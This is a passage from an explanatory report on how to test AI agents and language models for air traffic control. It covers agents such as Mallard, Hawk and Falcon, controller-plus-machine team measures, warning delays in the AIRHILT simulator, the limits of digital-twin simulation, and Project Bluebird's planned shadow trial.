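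Kent and colleagues designed their agent, Mallard, to check for the kind of weakness the assessor found in Hawk and Falcon. Before each instruction, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic, with different winds, slow pilots and a radio failure in which aircraft get no new instructions for 15 minutes. A plan that depends on a later instruction to keep aircraft apart should fail the radio-failure test.

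If the simulation shows a conflict, Mallard works as follows:

1. It takes the earliest conflict and tries the first option on a ranked list, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or descending one of them.
2. It simulates the whole sector again, because the change may have removed other conflicts or created new ones.
3. If conflicts remain, it repeats the process for the next one, up to three changes deep.
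4. If it finds no complete solution, it undoes the latest change and tries the next option.

With five options for each conflict, there are at most 125 combinations of three changes. If they all fail, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, so the controller gets the hardest problems at short notice.

Mallard needs airspace where aircraft follow fixed, parallel lanes. Controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly familiar. Mallard resolved conflicts in early tests on a few exercises, but it has not yet been tested on the full exam.

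### Language models as controllers

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the communication skills that Project Bluebird left out. Nine language models played the controller for one light aircraft's flight around San Francisco Bay, replying to 36 recorded pilot transmissions. A tenth model graded a selection of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The graded replies averaged about 4.1 for both callsign handling and conciseness, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction.

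A human expert who graded 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher but also gave correctness the lowest scores. The expert could see the first set of scores, which may have increased the agreement. The grading model scored only the replies most similar to the real controller's, so the averages probably overstate the models' performance.

The models had no live traffic or weather data, so they often lacked the information needed to choose the right instruction. Stronger models have also appeared since, so these scores don't show the limit of what language models can do. But even a much better model would need the other aircraft's positions. This experiment tested communication, which Project Bluebird's tests of decision-making left out.

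Fluent but incorrect answers are a particular problem in an advisory system, because people tend to check fluent advice less carefully. One way to limit the risk is to have a conventional program find the solutions and use the language model only to filter or rank them. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes research of this kind, though its own method trains the model to make tactical decisions for small drones.

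### Why a competent machine may not make a competent pair

Suppose two advisory systems each propose 1,000 manoeuvres. The first makes 20 bad proposals, but its display shows controllers little that they can check, and they reject only 5, so 15 get through. The second makes 40 bad proposals but shows its assumptions clearly, and controllers reject 32, so 8 get through. The first system would do better if the machines were tested alone, but the second is safer when used with a controller.

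Timing can also distinguish an agent that acts alone from one that advises. An agent that controls B by itself can order a 20-degree left turn as late as 3:45. If it only advises, a proposal at 3:45 is too late because the controller still needs time to judge it. An agent built to act alone may not be designed to propose the turn earlier.

This matters for Project Bluebird because its plan was to see how far an autonomous controller could get and then "step back" to nearer-term uses, as the Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta of *Aerospace America*. For one of these uses, decision support, the agents would need a new test that includes a human controller.

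For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision, and for Falcon it also showed the full plan. Controllers could often see what an agent was doing but still disagreed with it. For example, Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it was catching up at 12 knots, a rate at which a 10-mile gap takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5 miles. Controllers also could not understand why Hawk kept another aircraft on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route.

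Controllers became more negative as an agent repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may still not trust a transparent and safe agent if it doesn't meet their professional standards. These findings are preliminary and come from people who only watched, so they are better evidence of how controllers judge an agent than of how well controllers would work with one.

Testing a pair also takes much longer than testing the machine alone. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that losses of separation happen less than once in 10,000 hours requires about 30,000 hours with no losses. Pepper and colleagues' simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so a machine could finish in 25 days. A controller working with it in real time for 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years.

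### What a team test should measure

A good test would have controllers work comparable traffic with and without the machine, and would also run the machine alone. Otherwise the researchers cannot tell whether controller and machine together do better than either alone. The table applies the main measures to A and B.

| Measure | Example | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts with the aid working | The aid marks A and B | Counting only losses of separation hides conflicts that the controller resolved very late |
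| Missed conflicts with the aid failing | Wrong wind data keep the aid silent about A and B | Controllers search harder if they know that a failure is coming |
| Time to take over | The machine hands B back to the controller | Pressing "accept" is not the same as giving the first correct instruction |
| Correct rejection of bad advice | The aid proposes turning B towards a third aircraft | Someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score, so the test must also count good advice rejected |
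| Workload | The controller rates it before, during and after the failure | A low average can hide a short overload |
| Skill after months of use | The controller resolves A and B without the aid | Skill may change for other reasons, such as a change in traffic |

None of the experiments described so far followed controllers through months of use, so they offer little help with the last row. A centre could test controllers' unaided performance before introducing the aid and again after six and twelve months, and compare them with colleagues who had never used it. A third group could switch the aid off for one shift a week, which would show whether regular practice prevents the loss of skill.

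Project Bluebird's grading method would suit this study because instructors can apply it to both people and machines. The basic exercises would be too easy for licensed controllers, though, so the centre would need harder ones. Several instructors should grade each recording because two instructors often disagree.

### How delays enter a test

AIRHILT is a simulator for testing assistants that monitor radio calls and camera images, track aircraft, and give a spoken warning when they detect a conflict. In *AIRHILT*, Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) tried it on runway conflicts. In one, a pilot cleared to land on runway 01 reads back "runway 19", and the tower misses the error and then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

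The first warning came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition was the slowest step at 5.9 seconds, while image recognition took 0.4 seconds and producing the spoken warning took 0.9. These times need not add up to the total, because the researchers timed recognition from the radio transmission and the warning from the start of the conflict. A faster program might not remove all of the speech recognition delay if the 5.9 seconds include the time the speaker took to finish.

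An aircraft landing at 140 knots travels about 550 metres in 7.7 seconds. That measurement stops when the warning starts to play, before anyone has heard, understood or acted on it. A test of the human and machine together would have to keep timing until the first correct action. Garib and colleagues had not tried to make the assistant fast and had not yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers.

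The same delay would matter less for A and B, but it would still use some of the margin. By the earlier estimate, an advisory for a 10-degree turn has to appear by 2:22. If the advice depends on a radio request from B's pilot, the pilot has to make that request by about 2:16 to allow for speech recognition, even if the software then finds a solution instantly.

### What simulations leave out

A rare failure can surprise each controller only once, so a study with few controllers gives weak evidence of how often they miss one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that controllers miss fewer than one in 20 bad advisories when they are not expecting them, a study would need 59 controllers, all of whom reject the first bad advisory they see. MAHALO, one of the larger experiments, had 34 controllers, and many others had fewer than 20. Sessions of an hour or two are also too short for controllers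 to get used to good advice as they would over months.

Simulations with simplified traffic leave out many of the reasons advice goes wrong. Some have no wind, and in some every pilot obeys at once. Pepper and colleagues' simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy of real airspace built from operational data. It varies how aircraft climb and descend, and it can include pilots who respond late or misunderstand an instruction.

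That variation is large. For descending Boeing 737-800s in one week of real traffic, the twin's single best prediction of the descent rate was off by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. An error of 566 feet a minute puts the predicted altitude off by more than the 1,000-foot vertical minimum in less than two minutes, so a test in which aircraft descend exactly as predicted leaves out a common source of bad advice.

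Replaying recorded traffic has a different weakness, because aircraft outside the sector under test follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If the agent sends B into the next sector at an awkward level, no neighbouring controller objects or moves another aircraft out of the way. However, people can control adjacent sectors in the twin. In an earlier trial that Karp and Iannotta describe, an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled the layer above.

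### A live trial without control authority

In a shadow trial, a machine receives live data but cannot instruct real aircraft. Project Bluebird planned one for 2026. Flight data would leave the London Area Control Centre at Swanwick through a one-way link, and the AI agent would direct only digital copies of the aircraft. The researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described the trial as an aim, and the ability to handle live data was under development.

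Such a trial could run for months and include storms, unusual requests and faulty data as often as they occur in practice. It would show how often the machine raises false alerts or gives bad advice in ordinary work, which staged failures cannot establish. It could also reveal local agreements that the developers did not know about.

The comparison becomes less certain after each decision. If the working controller turns B at minute 0, the live data no longer show what would have happened without the turn, or whether the machine would have noticed the conflict in time. If the agent turns the digital A instead, its traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and everything that follows depends on the simulation.

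A shadow trial tests only the machine unless a person uses its advice. Controllers at a separate desk could receive the advisories and accept or reject them before seeing what their colleague on duty did. They would face real traffic, time limits and unstaged failures, but they would not be responsible for the aircraft, and no pilots would call them. The trial would not show whether the tool erodes skill, because these controllers would go back to working without it on their next ordinary shift.
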